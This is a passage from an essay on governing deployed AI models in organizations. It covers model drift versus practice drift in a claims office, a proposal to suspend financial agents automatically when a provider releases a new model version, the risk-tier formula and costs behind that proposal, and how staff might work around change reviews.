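| New York City hiring law | The age of the last audit | Employer | No |

The chemical rule comes closest to covering practice drift because it treats procedures and equipment alike, but it still depends on someone recognizing the change.

### Two teams with half the evidence each

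A data team usually knows the model's version, inputs and error rate, while a safety or compliance team knows about staffing, training, procedures and incidents. To work out how many errors get through, an organization needs both the error rate and the share of errors that get caught, but it's possible that neither team has both figures.

Suppose the data team in the claims office accepts a model error rate of up to 3%, and the safety team accepts a catch rate as low as 80%. The model's error rate then rises from 2% to 3%, while the clerks' catch rate falls from 90% to 80%. Both teams can truthfully report that they are within their limits, although missed errors have tripled from 20 to 60 a month. A joint limit of 50 missed errors a month would have revealed the problem while still allowing either change alone. But someone has to be responsible for that limit and have access to both rates.

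A study from Delft University of Technology helps explain why nobody may be responsible for the interaction between model drift and organizational drift. For *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, Dobbe and Wolters (2024) asked people who design and manage machine-learning models in the financial industry to draw the main steps of their work. The combined map showed them experimenting with a model, deploying it, and operating it. Dobbe and Wolters found that the map focused on technical components and left out much of their context, including the people affected, how the organization makes decisions, and the final outcomes. They also criticize treating harms such as discrimination as flaws in a technical design, because this leaves the harms to developers, who can't solve them alone.

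One study reviewed the literature and grouped the weaknesses that arise when people use a model into eight dimensions. Interviews about two real applications supported these dimensions and revealed seven challenges in dealing with them. The findings are decent evidence of a gap between technical monitoring and the wider work around a model, but all the organizations involved relied on one outside company for their MLOps practices. The research took place in late 2021 and early 2022, before the rapid spread of generative AI, and nobody had tested the resulting guidelines in practice. The study also didn't measure whether closing the gap reduces harm.

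When the model is rented, the provider holds a third piece of the evidence. Facchini points out that accountability normally rests on the assumption that whoever has to explain a system also controls it. The claims office has to answer for its letters, but only the provider knows exactly when and how the model changed.

### Suspending a model when its provider updates it

One response is to treat every new version as a reason to stop. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes this for financial institutions that use *agents*, systems in which a language model plans and carries out tasks with other software. It would replace the usual list of models, which people update occasionally, with software that controls which agents may run.

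The software checks with the provider which version each agent is using, hourly for the riskiest agents, daily for the middle tier, and weekly for the rest. If the version has changed, the software immediately suspends the agent and discards the old baseline for its behavior. The agent can return only after passing new tests. Narayanan and Nagaraj allow no exceptions in the top two tiers because, they argue, the institution doesn't make the provider's releases, so its ordinary change control would miss them.

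This check would turn a provider's announced update into a declared change, but it relies on the version the provider reports, so it can miss version drift. It also runs at intervals, so the claims office could process about 2,300 claims before noticing a new version if it checked weekly, or about 14 if it checked hourly.

Practice drift can also put an agent in the wrong tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj calculate risk as

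R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T,

where I is the potential harm from 1 to 10, A is the agent's autonomy from 1 to 5, and T is a score up to 20 for the tools it can use. An agent has an autonomy of 1 if a person approves every action and 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. With I = 8 and T = 5, a fully supervised agent scores 6.8, which puts it in the lowest tier. If staff start approving everything unread, its real autonomy is close to 5 and its score should be 26, in the middle tier. But the automatic triggers are shifts in the agent's stated reasoning, failures in other agents and new model versions, and none of them measures how carefully people review its actions. The system does catch one kind of change by users, because it also suspends an agent when somebody edits its standing instructions without approval.

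Each top-tier agent needs at least 500 sample runs for its new baseline, each middle-tier agent 200, and each lowest-tier agent 50, and people must review at least a tenth of them. Narayanan and Nagaraj illustrate their system with 17 simulated agents. If all 17 used the same language model, one update to that model would require at least 3,550 runs, and people would have to review at least 355 of them. The simulation used synthetic data and didn't test the suspension rule, so there is no evidence yet of how often the rule would prevent harm.

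While the agent is suspended, its claims have to wait or go to clerks. If testing takes three of the claims office's 20 working days in a month, that affects 1,500 claims. At 15 minutes each, clerks would need 375 hours to decide them all, and they may have had little recent practice at deciding claims alone. With six updates a year, the agent would be out of use for 18 working days. A backlog could also push clerks to check less carefully once the agent returns, so the safeguard might itself cause practice drift.

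Suspending a model during tests, instead of letting it run, prevents only the harm it would do in that time. Update A adds 27 wrong letters a month, or about 4 in three working days. Few insurers would spend 375 hours to prevent 4 wrong letters that they could correct later. Suspension makes more sense for an agent that executes trades or sends money irreversibly, because three days with a faulty model could be disastrous.

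Narayanan and Nagaraj recognize this trade-off elsewhere in their design. When an agent's stated reasoning shifts moderately, a person reviews the agent while it keeps running, because needless shutdowns are expensive. They could have included a similar middle step for new versions of low-risk agents. Buyers can also avoid many suspensions by using a fixed snapshot.

### Would people work around the reviews?

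A critic could object that reviewing every change would be self-defeating, because busy managers might describe updates as replacements in kind, split a large change into small ones, or approve forms without reading them. Snook's account of practical drift would similarly predict that the review remains a formal requirement after people have stopped doing it properly.

The experiments with Anthropic's paid testers and with X-ray images of luggage suggest that reviewers who see a hundred harmless updates for every harmful one may also become careless, though neither experiment involved change reviews.

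The objection justifies reserving people's attention for changes that matter, but it doesn't justify leaving changes unexamined. The appendix to the Code of Federal Regulations already allows a short checklist for minor, well-understood changes and recommends a full hazard evaluation for complex ones. A claims office could automate the first step by running stored cases through each new version of the model and calling a reviewer only if errors rise on some type of claim. It could also use seeded errors to check for practice drift, with a review whenever the catch rate falls below its limit.

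These triggers wouldn't depend on anyone declaring a change, but people could work around them too. A manager under pressure to meet the limit might choose easier seeded errors to test their own team, so someone else should choose them.
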